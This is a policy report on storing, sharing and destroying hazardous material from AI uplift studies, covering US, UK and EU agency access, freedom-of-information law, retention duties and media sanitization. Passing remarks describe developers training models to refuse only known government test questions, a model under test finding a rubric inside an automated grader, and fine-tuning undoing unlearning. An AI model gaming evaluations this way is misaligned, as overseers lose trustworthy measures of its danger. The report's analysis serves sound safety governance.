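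The June executive order described earlier, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides a second US route, which covers only hacking ability. Developers can choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The White House finalised the framework for this access in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

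The Energy Department owns most of the US national laboratories, and contractors run most of them. The laboratories work with companies under individual agreements, so there is no standard package of files. Los Alamos used a harmless task in its own pilot, so it had little hazardous material to receive. Laboratories can also see material through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government that the NIST centre convenes. Ten national laboratories were members when it started in 2024.

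The UK AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, also tests models by voluntary arrangement. It reports its findings to the developer and publishes some of them. The British government has published general memoranda with several AI companies, but these don't set rules for storing or returning a rubric.

Of the four, only the EU AI Office can demand material by law. Under the EU's AI Act, it can ask the developers of the most capable general-purpose models for documents and can evaluate the models itself. Many developers have signed a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, including evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The code lists human uplift studies among the evaluations a developer might run.

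The samples have to be random, so a company can't pick five uninformative ones. If it counted each participant's whole transcript as one sample, five samples would be half the transcripts from the example study's model group. Sampling single replies would be better, and the code seems to allow that too.

| Body | What it normally receives | Basis | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Model access, often without safeguards | Voluntary agreement | Feedback to the developer; public reports reportedly paused |
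| US national laboratories | Depends on the project | Individual contract or research agreement | Test results, sometimes a published paper |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Model access | Voluntary agreement | Findings for the developer, some published |
| AI Office (EU) | Findings and sample outputs; more on request | AI Act and code of practice | Questions, requests for changes, possible fines |

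As far as the public record shows, none of these bodies routinely receives a full set of study material, so the firm can reasonably ask why a partner wants one.

### Why would a government keep its own questions secret?

A government may also send files to the company, such as test questions for the company's model to answer. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark built with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, which experts selected and PhD-level evaluators reviewed. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, since the same process could make a useful material or a harmful one.

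Scale tested about 30 models. On average, they answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. The models' risk assessments often differed from the experts', and the models usually answered a question even when they had identified harmful uses for it.

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely distributed ones. A model that has seen the questions may look safer than it is. A developer that knows which 600 questions the government will ask could train the model to refuse only those, and not thousands of similar ones. The UK institute said in 2024 that it kept its methods confidential because people could manipulate the tests if they knew the details.

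Keeping questions secret is hard once testing begins. If Scale put every question to every model, it collected about 18,000 answers, and every developer whose model it reached over the internet received all the questions. Those developers may have agreed not to keep them, but retention terms have the exceptions described earlier. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the US centre began working in March with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. One way would be to use a secure enclave like those described earlier.

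If the questions are secret, the company can't check the answer key for mistakes, as with SecureBio's private evaluations. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu makes a similar objection to the executive order's hacking tests. The National Security Agency both sets the threshold for these tests and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. She recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Such a centre could also review a disputed chemistry question by reading both the question and the company's complaint, so that neither side would have to show its files to the other. Liu acknowledges that involving a centre would take extra time.

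### Which security rules apply to the government's copy?

A US agency may mark what it receives as controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. The material must fit a category in a government register, so an official can't apply the label just because a document looks alarming. Two likely categories for a rubric are export-controlled information and confidential business information.

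The firm's own copy doesn't become CUI just because the government also has one. The federal CUI regulation excludes information that a private organisation keeps on its own systems and that didn't come from an agency or from work for one. But if the partner adds comments to the rubric and sends it back, the annotated version may be CUI, in which case the firm has to protect it to the government's standard. The partner's secret test questions may also arrive marked as CUI.

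The usual standard for private computer systems is NIST SP 800-171. The version the Defense Department applies has 110 requirements, covering things like who can log in, how the firm encrypts files, and how it checks for intruders. A restricted workspace with good logs would meet some of these requirements, but graders' personal laptops would almost certainly not meet the standard.

A defence contract brings stricter duties. Suppose the partner is a military laboratory that pays the firm to write part of the rubric. If that part has a military application and the Defense Department restricts its distribution, it is "controlled technical information", a category of CUI. The standard contract clause then requires the firm to meet SP 800-171, to use a cloud service with approved security, and to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. The firm must pass these duties on to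 any subcontractor who handles the information, possibly including a freelance grader.

Bringing every system up to this standard would be expensive for a study with 20 participants. The firm could instead write the government's part in a separate workspace that only the necessary people can access. Before signing, it should also ask which documents the agency expects to mark as CUI, because finding out during grading that the rubric is one of them could stop the work for weeks.

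Britain has no exact equivalent. Its officials mark most everyday government information OFFICIAL, and add SENSITIVE where a leak would do more damage. The marking sets out how civil servants should handle the file, but it binds an outside firm only if a contract requires it. In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep what they obtain confidential, protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and request only data that is strictly necessary for their work. A company that receives a broad request from the AI Office can therefore ask why the office needs each document.

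### Can the firm ask for the file back?

A firm that lends a rubric to a private consultant can require him to destroy it, but a US agency may not be able to accept that condition. Federal law defines a record as recorded information that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business and that it keeps, or should keep, as evidence of its work or for the value of the data. Agencies may dispose of records only under schedules that the National Archives approves, even if they have agreed to other terms in a contract.

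Duplicates that officials keep only for convenience aren't records, so the partner agency might be able to delete nine of the ten copies on its staff's computers but have to keep the tenth. If officials relied on the rubric to advise that a model was too dangerous to release, they would have a good argument for keeping it, because it is evidence for that advice. The agency and the National Archives, not the firm, decide what must be kept.

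A British department's files are public records too, but the department has more freedom to destroy those not worth preserving. Once somebody has requested information, however, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 makes it an offence to destroy it in order to prevent its release.

The EU rule is the most favourable to the sender. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to delete data as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose, subject to other laws on keeping records. An official could still argue that a sample of transcripts remains useful for judging the next version of the model.

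### Can a member of the public request it?

Anyone can ask a US agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and none covers information solely because it would be dangerous if misused.

In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a resident of Washington state used the Freedom of Information Act to request maps showing how far an explosion at a naval weapons depot would reach. The Navy refused because the maps could help someone attack the depot, and relied on an exemption for internal personnel rules. The Supreme Court decided that the exemption covered only matters such as hiring and staff discipline. It suggested that the government could classify such information, use an exemption for law-enforcement records, or ask Congress for a new law.

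A CUI label isn't an exemption either. The agency holding the firm's rubric would have to find a better reason:

- If the rubric is properly classified, it is exempt. But the government probably can't classify a privately written rubric that it doesn't own or control.
- If another statute forbids release, the rubric is exempt. The Defense Department can also withhold some export-controlled technical data with military uses, but that power doesn't extend to NIST.
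- If the rubric is confidential commercial information, it is exempt. This is likely to be the firm's best argument.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. An evaluation firm that sells its services should be able to meet both conditions if it marks the rubric as confidential and gets the assurance in writing. Agencies generally have to tell a business when someone requests its confidential information, so the business can object.

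A university is in a worse position than a company. In 1974, a federal appeals court in Washington decided that a non-commercial scientist's research design wasn't commercial information, because he wasn't engaged in trade. A professor who writes a rubric without pay and sends it to NIST may therefore have less protection than a company that sends an identical one, even though the hazard is the same. She could instead let the evaluation firm own and submit the document.

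The type of agreement also affects how long material stays protected. Scale and CAISSI built DualChem under a cooperative research and development agreement, which covers joint work between federal laboratories and companies. The statute behind these agreements forbids the agency to disclose confidential commercial information that it gets from its partner. The agency can also protect comparable information that the joint work produces, but only for up to five years. Commercial secrets often lose their value in that time, but a rubric for a dangerous chemical step may remain just as hazardous, so the partners should consider before the work starts who will write the most sensitive parts.

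British law is closer to what a safety researcher would want. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information whose release would be likely to endanger someone's health or safety, and information that must be kept secret to safeguard national security. Officials must weigh the public interest before using either exemption, but for a working protocol it should clearly favour withholding. A third exemption covers information that the department obtained in confidence from someone else. It would protect the rubric as the firm sent it, but not the department's own notes about it.

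EU institutions also have to consider public requests for documents they have received. They must refuse if release would undermine public security. They also refuse to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If it isn't clear whether to release a document, they normally consult the company first.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
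|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for danger to the public | None in general | Yes, with a public-interest test | Yes, for public security |
| Best ground for a private rubric | Confidential commercial information | Safety, national security or confidence | Public security or commercial interests |
| Can the sender require deletion? | Not if the copy is a federal record | Not as of right | Authorities must delete data they no longer need |

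There is no published case of anyone using a freedom-of-information request to seek an uplift study's rubric, let alone obtain one. The law would probably protect most of these files most of the time. The risk is careless handling, such as an unmarked attachment that reaches an official who doesn't know what it is.

### Is sharing worth the risk?

One member of the expert panel that Atanda and colleagues consulted warned that once information is given to the government, even on a need-to-know basis, its further spread is very difficult to control. This is one person's view, and Atanda and colleagues don't report any leak that prompted it. But it fits NIST's explanation that evaluators from across government may take part in its centre's tests. If the partner agency passes the rubric to four other agencies and three people read it at each, the rubric has 12 new readers whose names the firm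 may never learn. The warning also applies to RAND's own framework, which recommends need-to-know sharing for high-risk results.

The people who receive the material can also change. HeadTopics reports that CAISI had no permanent leader and that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Tom's Hardware noted in May that the centre had no permanent legal standing. An official who promised the firm that only his team would read the threat memo may have left by the time the team moves to another office.

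In October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million in public money and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports that it will be an independent non-profit. OpenAI and Anthropic are each providing £100 million in credits for their models, and Google DeepMind's biosecurity experts will join its research. British officials might naturally ask the lab for advice on a difficult rubric, and a competitor's staff could then read the rubric from the company in the example study. There is no sign that the lab will receive such files, but the company's agreement with a British partner should cover the possibility.

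The argument for sharing is that agencies know things that companies don't. An intelligence service may know what a particular group has tried and where it got stuck, while a company's experts have to guess this from published cases. The service could therefore notice if a threat memo names the wrong step as the main obstacle. Fenkell described the DualChem partnership in similar terms, saying that Scale knew how to build tests, while the government had expertise across different risks and chose chemistry as the subject. Agencies can also respond in ways a company can't, for instance by warning suppliers to look out for certain orders.

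The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argued in its comments to NIST, *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024), that AI safety institutes were well placed to help set norms for sharing sensitive chemical and biological information. Nearly two years later, the Forum's own preliminary tiers are still more specific about uplift studies than anything these institutes have published. The tiers would allow government agencies to see even the most restricted material when it bears on a decision they have to make.

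That last condition seems right, and it narrows the request considerably. The government's special knowledge is most useful for checking the threat memo and the choice of task, and it also helps in judging the findings. It is much less useful for marking 20 novices' plans, which any competent grader can do. The case for discussing the threat early is therefore stronger than the case for sending the whole archive at the end.

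### Four ways to share less

The firm can often give officials what they need without giving them a file.

**A written summary** is the simplest option. It might report that six of the ten participants with the model completed a certain step, compared with one of the ten without it, and that two graders agreed on 18 of the 20 plans. An official can act on this and store it safely. But she can't judge the rubric from it, so a summary works best when someone independent has already checked the study.

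**An oral briefing** lets officials ask questions. The experts can explain why novices fail at a step, and they leave no written account if they take their slides with them. But officials will take notes, which may be federal records, so the firm should refer to steps by number and not share the list that matches numbers to steps. Export rules also apply to what a US expert tells the UK institute.

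**On-site reading** allows a real check because officials can examine the rubric and threat memo at the firm, as an outside reviewer would. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court decided that data held by a private research group did not become agency records merely because the government had paid for the research and had a right to obtain the data. By the same reasoning, a rubric that never leaves the firm should usually be safe from US records requests. But any report the officials write belongs to the agency.

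A drawback of on-site reading is that visitors with classified knowledge may see that the threat memo is wrong but be unable to explain why in the firm's office. They would have to discuss it in a secure building and come back with an unclassified conclusion, such as "test step 3 instead of step 4".

**A time-limited loan** suits officials who need to work with a document for several weeks, for example to mark a sample of plans against the rubric. Sending a copy and asking for it back is unreliable in the United States, because the copy may become an agency record. It would be better to give officials accounts in the firm's restricted workspace that expire on a set date. US courts consider, among other things, whether the owner meant to keep control of a document and whether the agency could use it as it liked. An agreement that keeps control with the firm and limits the agency's use should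 help, but a court might still treat the document as the agency's if officials rely heavily on it.

| Method | What officials can check | What the agency keeps | Best use in the example study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Whether the findings call for action | The summary | Results for most officials |
| Oral briefing | The experts' reasoning | Officials' notes | Early discussion of the threat |
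| On-site reading | The memo and rubric themselves | Officials' notes and verdict | Threat memo and rubric |
| Time-limited loan | A sample of the grading | Their own marks, and possibly the document | Graded submissions, if officials need to mark some |

For the example study, the partner would probably be satisfied with a briefing before the tasks are written, one visit to read the rubric, and a summary of the results. If officials then find a serious problem, they can ask for specific transcripts. This would be much less convenient for a partner on another continent, or one with 700 plans to examine.

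### What should the agreement settle?

The company, the firm and the partner should all sign the agreement, because the company may own files that the firm holds. The executive order on hacking tests provides a useful starting list for model access. It mentions confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Ordinary confidentiality agreements often leave out insider risk, meaning the danger from a dishonest employee. For study material, the agreement should answer these questions:

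- Which numbered documents will officials see, and by which method?
- Which office and which people may read them?
- May the partner pass them to other agencies, contractors, foreign governments or outside laboratories, and who has to approve?
- What may the partner use them for? May it use them to train or test other models?
- Does the partner expect to mark anything as CUI or classify it, and who pays for the extra security?
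- Who owns comments, drafts and jointly written questions?
- Which copies can the partner return or delete, and which does it expect to keep as official records?
- How soon will the partner tell the firm about a public request, a leak or a suspected break-in?
- What feedback will the company get, and by when?
- What may each side publish?

The question of how the agency will use the material is easy to overlook. An agency might want to feed the rubric into its own automated grader, which is a sensible way to test many models. But every system that runs the grader would then hold the rubric, and a model under test might find it.

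The feedback clause should set a date for the feedback and the minimum it must contain, such as a list of the steps at which the model gave dangerous help. The company can't count on a public report of the government's conclusions while the US centre isn't publishing any. The company should also agree to protect the feedback, since the government's account of a weakness may be as sensitive as the rubric.

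CAISI changed its name within months of signing the May agreements, so a promise that only "CAISI" may read the rubric would already need interpretation. A sharing agreement should define the recipient by its function, require notice when another office takes over, and let the firm end access to any material the firm still controls. For copies the government has to keep, the firm can ask that the same restrictions bind whoever inherits them.

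## How long is the material kept, and how is it destroyed?

The government partner may have to keep its copy as an official record, but the firm and the company in the example study can choose how long to keep most of their own files. Nobody appears to have published a retention period for an uplift study's rubric or reference protocol. Several laws require AI companies to keep records of safety tests, but most of these laws cover much less than the whole archive, although a cautious lawyer might read them as covering all of it.

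### Reasons to keep it and reasons to destroy it

The company will probably release another model within a year and want to know whether it helps novices more than the last one did. That comparison is much easier with the same tasks and rubric. The old submissions are useful too, because new graders can re-mark a few to check that they are no stricter than the previous graders.

Keeping the submissions also lets the firm correct mistakes found later. If an expert discovers after a year that one point of the rubric was wrong, the firm can re-mark the 20 submissions in a few days. Without them, it would have to withdraw the result or run the study again. Outside reviewers and auditors also need to examine the submissions.

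The files should be destroyed because every copy can leak, and the risk grows with the number of copies and the number of years they are kept. Suppose each copy has a 0.5% chance of leaking in any year. That figure is invented, and real leaks aren't independent, but the pattern is realistic. With the 100 copies counted earlier, the chance of at least one leak within a year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. With four copies, it is about 2%. If the firm keeps those four copies for ten years, the chance rises to about 18%.

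The firm can therefore remove most of the risk soon after grading by destroying the working copies and keeping one archive copy and a backup. It can decide later when to destroy those.

The files also lose their value at different speeds. A table of coded scores stays useful to statisticians for decades and gives an attacker almost nothing, so the firm can reasonably keep it. A reference protocol becomes less useful for testing as models master the task, but its biology stays correct, so an attacker could still use it.

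### What do the AI laws require?

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has the longest fixed retention period. Developers who sign it agree to keep a "detailed description" of their model evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and must give it to the EU AI Office on request.

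A description of a study contains much less than the study material. The company could record that 20 novices took part, how the firm chose and trained the graders, how often the graders agreed, and how many participants passed each numbered step, without saying what the steps were. However, the code doesn't define "detailed", and a company that destroyed its rubric after one year might struggle to answer the AI Office's questions in year eight.

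Summaries of the code can make the duty sound broader than it is. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, on the explanatory website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, refers to "detailed records of safety and risk management activities". A firm that relied on that phrase might keep every transcript for ten years.

The code sets a separate five-year retention period for records of serious incidents, counted from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later. These records can be hazardous because they describe the model outputs that led to the harm and the inputs that produced them. An ordinary uplift study shouldn't cause such an incident.

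Signing the code is optional, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says developers have a strong incentive to sign because regulators will presume that a developer who follows the code complies with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories promise not to undermine outside evaluations by storing or analysing the evaluators' inputs and outputs. The contract in the example study should therefore state which transcripts the firm allows the company to keep.

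California's duty is narrower. Section 22757.12 of the state's frontier AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), allows a developer to redact the safety documents it has to publish, for example to protect public safety. The developer must then keep the unredacted information for five years. The law doesn't specify when the five years begin, so the date of publication is a sensible starting point.

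The original version of New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposed a much broader duty. Large developers had to record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate the procedure, and keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. An outsider can't replicate an uplift study without the tasks and the rubric, so this duty might well have covered both.

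The state repealed that text about three months later. The replacement, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the replication duty and copies California's five-year rule on redacted information. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert, the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the old text in an archive of AI laws, labels it as enacted, so a compliance officer who relied only on that copy would plan to keep far more than the amended law requires.

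Illinois has the same five-year rule and adds one for audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and keep the unredacted audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". "A frontier model" presumably means the model the report covers. Read literally, it could mean any frontier model, and a company that always had one deployed could then never destroy a report. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

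The audit report has to describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed, but it can do so without quoting a protocol. The company may require auditors to read the material on its premises, and may stop them from taking notes or from copying or keeping documents. The audit therefore needn't create more copies. However, a company that destroyed its rubric shortly before the audit would have to explain why.

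All three state laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, not to the evaluation firm. So the firm can return the company's files and delete its own copies unless another rule or the contract requires it to keep them.

### Redacting a report or writing a new one

Under the state rules, the way a company drafts its public report can affect how long it has to keep the rubric. If it writes a 40-page report with the rubric as an appendix, then blacks out the appendix before posting the report online, it has to keep the rubric for five years. If it instead writes a five-page summary that never contained the rubric, it hasn't redacted anything, so the five-year rule probably doesn't apply. California, New York and Illinois only require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

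Writing a new document protects the files better than redacting the original, but it is worse for readers. When a company redacts a passage, it has to describe what it removed and why, so outsiders at least know that the passage exists. A new summary doesn't show that anything was left out, though the company could add a sentence saying that it omitted the grading criteria. The company can't use the summary to hide a bad result, because all three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

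### Export and ethics records

US export regulations require exporters to keep records for five years. This period generally starts from the export or the end of the transaction under the EAR, and from the expiry of the licence under the ITAR. The EU's dual-use regulation also sets five years, counted from the end of the calendar year of the export. These rules mainly concern who received what, when and under which authority. However, the EAR's list of records includes contracts, correspondence and notes, so the firm might have to keep an email that quotes the rubric, which is another reason to refer to files by number.

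If a US agency asks for a particular record, the firm can't destroy it without that agency's written permission, even after five years. An inspector may also ask why the firm decided that a rubric needed no licence, so if the firm plans to destroy the rubric sooner, whoever classified it should first record the reasoning and the control list entry, but not the procedure.

The Common Rule, which governs human-subjects research that the US federal government conducts or supports, requires ethics boards to keep their records of a study for at least three years after the research ends. These records include the research proposal, the sample consent form and the board's correspondence. If a researcher attaches the reference protocol to the proposal to show the board exactly what participants will do, the board must keep the protocol too. The researcher can instead describe the risks to participants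 and let a board member read the protocol at the firm.

The table summarises these duties. The last column assumes that the firm has kept the rubric out of emails, proposals and published reports.

| Rule | What someone must keep | Minimum period | Does it cover the rubric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Detailed description of evaluations and results | 10 years after the model goes on the market | Probably not, but "detailed" is undefined |
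| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Information on serious incidents | 5 years | No |
| California SB 53 | Information redacted from required public documents | 5 years | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same | 5 years | No |
| Illinois Act | The same | 5 years | No |
| Illinois Act | Unredacted audit report | While a model is deployed, plus 5 years | No |
| EAR and ITAR | Records of exports | 5 years | Generally not |
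| Common Rule (federally supported studies) | Ethics board's records | 3 years after the research ends | No |

If the company releases its model on 1 March 2027 and withdraws it three years later, it has to keep the description for the AI Office until at least March 2037. In March 2032, it can delete any passage redacted from its launch report. It has to keep its first Illinois audit report until March 2035 on the narrower reading of the law. These dates don't determine when the company should destroy the 20 submissions.

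### When a lawsuit stops deletion

A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting anything that might be evidence. In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence usually begins when an organisation can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be months before anyone files one. The organisation's lawyers then tell staff to suspend scheduled destruction, including automatic deletion. Courts can penalise a party that loses relevant files, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

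A hold can also affect people outside the dispute. On 13 May 2025, in a copyright suit brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that ChatGPT users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but it had to save new logs until 26 September 2025, and after that it still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

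An evaluation firm that ran its sessions that June on an ordinary OpenAI account would have expected OpenAI to delete the transcripts from its logs after 30 days. OpenAI would instead have kept them for months under a court order in a dispute about newspaper articles. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. A firm can prepare for such an order by limiting what its provider stores.

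In the example study, a hold might follow a participant's injury claim or a dispute between the firm and the company over the result. The firm shouldn't leave 100 copies where they are for three years. It can ask the other side, or the court, to let it preserve one complete set on an offline machine and delete the duplicates. It shouldn't delete them before getting that agreement, because a duplicate may contain evidence of its own, such as when a grader opened it.

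If the other side wants to read the rubric, the firm can ask for a protective order, which restricts who may see evidence and what they may do with it. The judge might allow one independent expert to read the rubric at the firm's office. When the case ends, someone has to lift the hold in writing. Otherwise staff may keep the files for years because they aren't sure whether they can delete them.

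### Destroying the files, step by step

The map of where files end up, described earlier, should already list the copies of the material. To find any it missed, the person in charge of the material checks the map against the access log and asks each reader about downloads, printouts, personal backups and easily forgotten copies, such as a whiteboard photo on someone's phone.

Before the material is deleted, a lawyer or compliance officer checks for legal holds, retention duties, unanswered government requests and promises in the contract that would prevent deletion. One person from the firm and one from the company should approve the deletion, because either may be unaware of the other's disputes.

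**Sanitizing the storage** means making the data on it unrecoverable, which moving a file to the recycle bin does not do. The July draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) defined sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". The level of effort matters because a method that prevents a curious colleague from recovering the data may not stop a data-recovery laboratory.

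The current guidance is NIST SP 800-88 Revision 2, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which replaced a 2014 version. Cyber Compliance Watch's *NIST SP 800-88*, a secondary summary, describes its three levels of sanitization. "Clear" overwrites the storage that a user can reach and protects against casual recovery. "Purge" uses stronger techniques, including destroying an encryption key, to resist laboratory recovery methods. "Destroy" makes the device unusable, for example by shredding or burning it.

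| Method | Where it suits the example study | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | An ordinary hard disk that the firm will reuse for harmless work | Solid-state drives and memory sticks may keep old data in areas that the user can't reach |
| Destroying the key | Cloud storage, encrypted laptops, large archives | A surviving key or an unencrypted copy |
| Physical destruction | Paper, memory sticks, the offline machine's disk | A small chip can survive a coarse shredder; impossible for a cloud provider's disks |

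A firm that still uses the 2014 version of SP 800-88 has outdated instructions. According to NIST (2025), the revision replaced nearly all the details of techniques and tools with a recommendation to follow IEEE 2883 (an engineering standard for erasing storage), National Security Agency specifications, or a standard the organisation has approved. The exception is key destruction, which has a longer section of its own. A contract that requires deletion "under SP 800-88" should therefore also name which of these other standards applies and the level required.

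For the most dangerous documents in the example study, the firm could destroy the key and then shred the disk. Shredding protects against a mistake in the encryption, and the disk costs only perhaps a hundred dollars.

Editing a backup to remove one file is often impractical, so most organisations wait for old backups to expire. Suppose a firm backs up every night and keeps each backup for 90 days. If it deletes a rubric on 1 June, the last backup containing it dates from 31 May and expires on 29 August. If a server fails in July and the firm restores an old backup, it also restores the rubric. The firm should therefore keep a list of deleted file numbers and check it after every restoration, so that it can delete those files again.

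Each grader, subcontractor and storage provider should sign a statement confirming that they destroyed the material and listing the devices and accounts they checked, the method they used and the date. The statement makes people look for remaining copies and gives the firm a legal claim if it is false, but it doesn't prove that the files are gone. The firm can verify more if it lends graders laptops for the work and collects them afterwards.

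Some copies will remain. A model provider may keep exchanges for up to two years if its filters flagged them, as Anthropic does, and the government partner may have its official record. The firm should list these copies with their expected deletion dates and should not certify that everything is gone.

**The destruction record should contain no hazardous content.** An entry might read: "Item 0417, three copies, key destroyed and disk shredded 1 June 2028, last backup expires 29 August, two witnesses." It should leave out the file's title and the reason the file was dangerous.

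The firm could also record a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from its contents. The fingerprint can confirm that a suspected copy found online is identical to the original, but it won't match a copy that someone has retyped with even one comma changed. A thief who obtained the list of fingerprints could also use it to prove to a buyer that a stolen rubric was genuine, so the list belongs in a restricted file, separate from the record that auditors see.

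### When destroying a key fails

Key destruction is fast and works on a server at the other end of the world. If the encryption is sound, everyone who holds the encrypted file is left with gibberish. It fails in several situations:

- Someone has an unencrypted copy, such as a PDF that a grader downloaded.
- Another copy of the key survives in a backup, a safe or an employee's password manager.
- The drive held the file before anyone turned on encryption, and readable fragments remain.
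- The key depends on a password that a thief could guess.
- A thief copied the encrypted file and waits until someone can break the encryption.

The last problem is more serious for a reference protocol than for most secrets. A stolen credit card number is useless after the card expires, but a protocol that becomes readable in 20 years will probably still work.

When cloud providers manage the key, many wait before deleting it, often up to 30 days, so that customers can reverse a mistake. NIST reports that the new guidance clarifies when it may be acceptable to rely on externally managed keys. Before relying on a provider, the firm should ask whether the provider backs up keys and when those backups expire.

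The split key described earlier works well for destroying the archive. If the firm destroys its share and the spare in its safe, the company's share is useless by itself. Either organisation can therefore destroy the archive without the other's consent, which is reassuring if one distrusts the other but dangerous if a court has ordered them to preserve it. The contract should require both to agree before either destroys its share.

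The firm also needs more than one key. If one key protects everything, destroying it to delete the transcripts will also destroy the export records that the law requires the firm to keep. The simplest arrangement is to use a separate key for each group of files with the same deletion date, while still keeping submissions and score sheets under different keys.

### What survives deletion

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a chemistry case that shows the limits of deleting files. Researchers at a small US company had a model that designed possible medicines and normally avoided toxic molecules. For a conference on weapons risks, they set it to favor toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met the threshold they had set. The researchers made none of them. They wrote that they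 could easily erase the molecules but couldn't delete the knowledge of how to recreate them.

Deleting the list still removed a ready-made set of candidates that someone could have stolen, but the protection was modest because anyone with similar skills and software could produce another list in an afternoon. Deletion protects most when the material is hard to recreate, so deleting a rubric that took experts weeks to write and check protects more than deleting a transcript that anyone could reproduce by asking the same model the same question.

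If the company fixes the model so that the public can no longer get the answers in a transcript, the stored transcript may be one of the few places where they still exist. The company should delete it once engineers have finished testing the fix. Deletion achieves less for an open-weight model, because people can keep using the original version.

Deletion doesn't affect what graders remember, so the firm has to rely on its need-to-know limits and confidentiality agreements. The most dangerous part may also be the easiest to remember, since a short finding like "everyone fails at step 4" is much easier to recall than a 30-page protocol.

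**Derived documents.** The firm will probably reuse parts of the rubric in its next study, and an expert may put an example from it in a training slide. These copies remain after the original is deleted, and rewording them doesn't make them less useful to an attacker. Each new document should list the file numbers of its sources, so that the firm can find it later and decide whether it needs the same sensitivity grade.

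**Models and classifiers.** The company may use the transcripts to train a filter that detects dangerous requests. The filter remains after the company deletes the transcripts, which is desirable because blocking such requests was one purpose of the study. A filter that outputs only "allow" or "block" can't reproduce a protocol, but an attacker who could send it unlimited variations of a text might still learn which details triggered it.

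Training a chatbot on the material is riskier, because language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. Unlearning methods, which WMDP was built to test, are not yet dependable. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples could restore most of the hazardous capability that one leading method had seemed to remove. The reliable course is to keep reference protocols and rubrics out of chatbot training from the start.

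A deletion clause can cover models as well as files. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete certain photos, along with algorithms it had developed using users' photos. The contract in the example study could list which models the company may train on the transcripts and what happens to those models afterwards. It should probably let the company keep the safety filter, since deleting it would make the public less safe.

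The company may also need to keep some of the training transcripts so that engineers can train a new filter for its next model. If the filter only needs to recognise requests, the company could keep the prompts and delete the replies. A filter that checks the model's answers needs examples of dangerous answers, so the company would have to keep some of those replies.

### A retention schedule for the example study

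The schedule below is for a company that sells its model in the EU, has signed the code of practice and is large enough for the state laws to apply. "Judgement" marks a period that no law sets, so other teams could reasonably choose a different one.

| Item | How long to keep it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Working copies on laptops and in shared folders | 30 days after grading ends | Judgement |
| Drafts of the rubric and reference protocol | Until the experts approve the final version | Judgement |
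| Final rubric and reference protocol | While the company still uses them to compare models, with a yearly review and a limit of 5 years | Judgement |
| Threat memo | Until a newer memo replaces it, with a limit of 3 years | Judgement |
| Submissions, score sheets and graders' comments | 12 months after the final report | Judgement |
| Transcripts containing dangerous help | Until the company has fixed the problem and tested the fix, with a limit of 12 months | Judgement |
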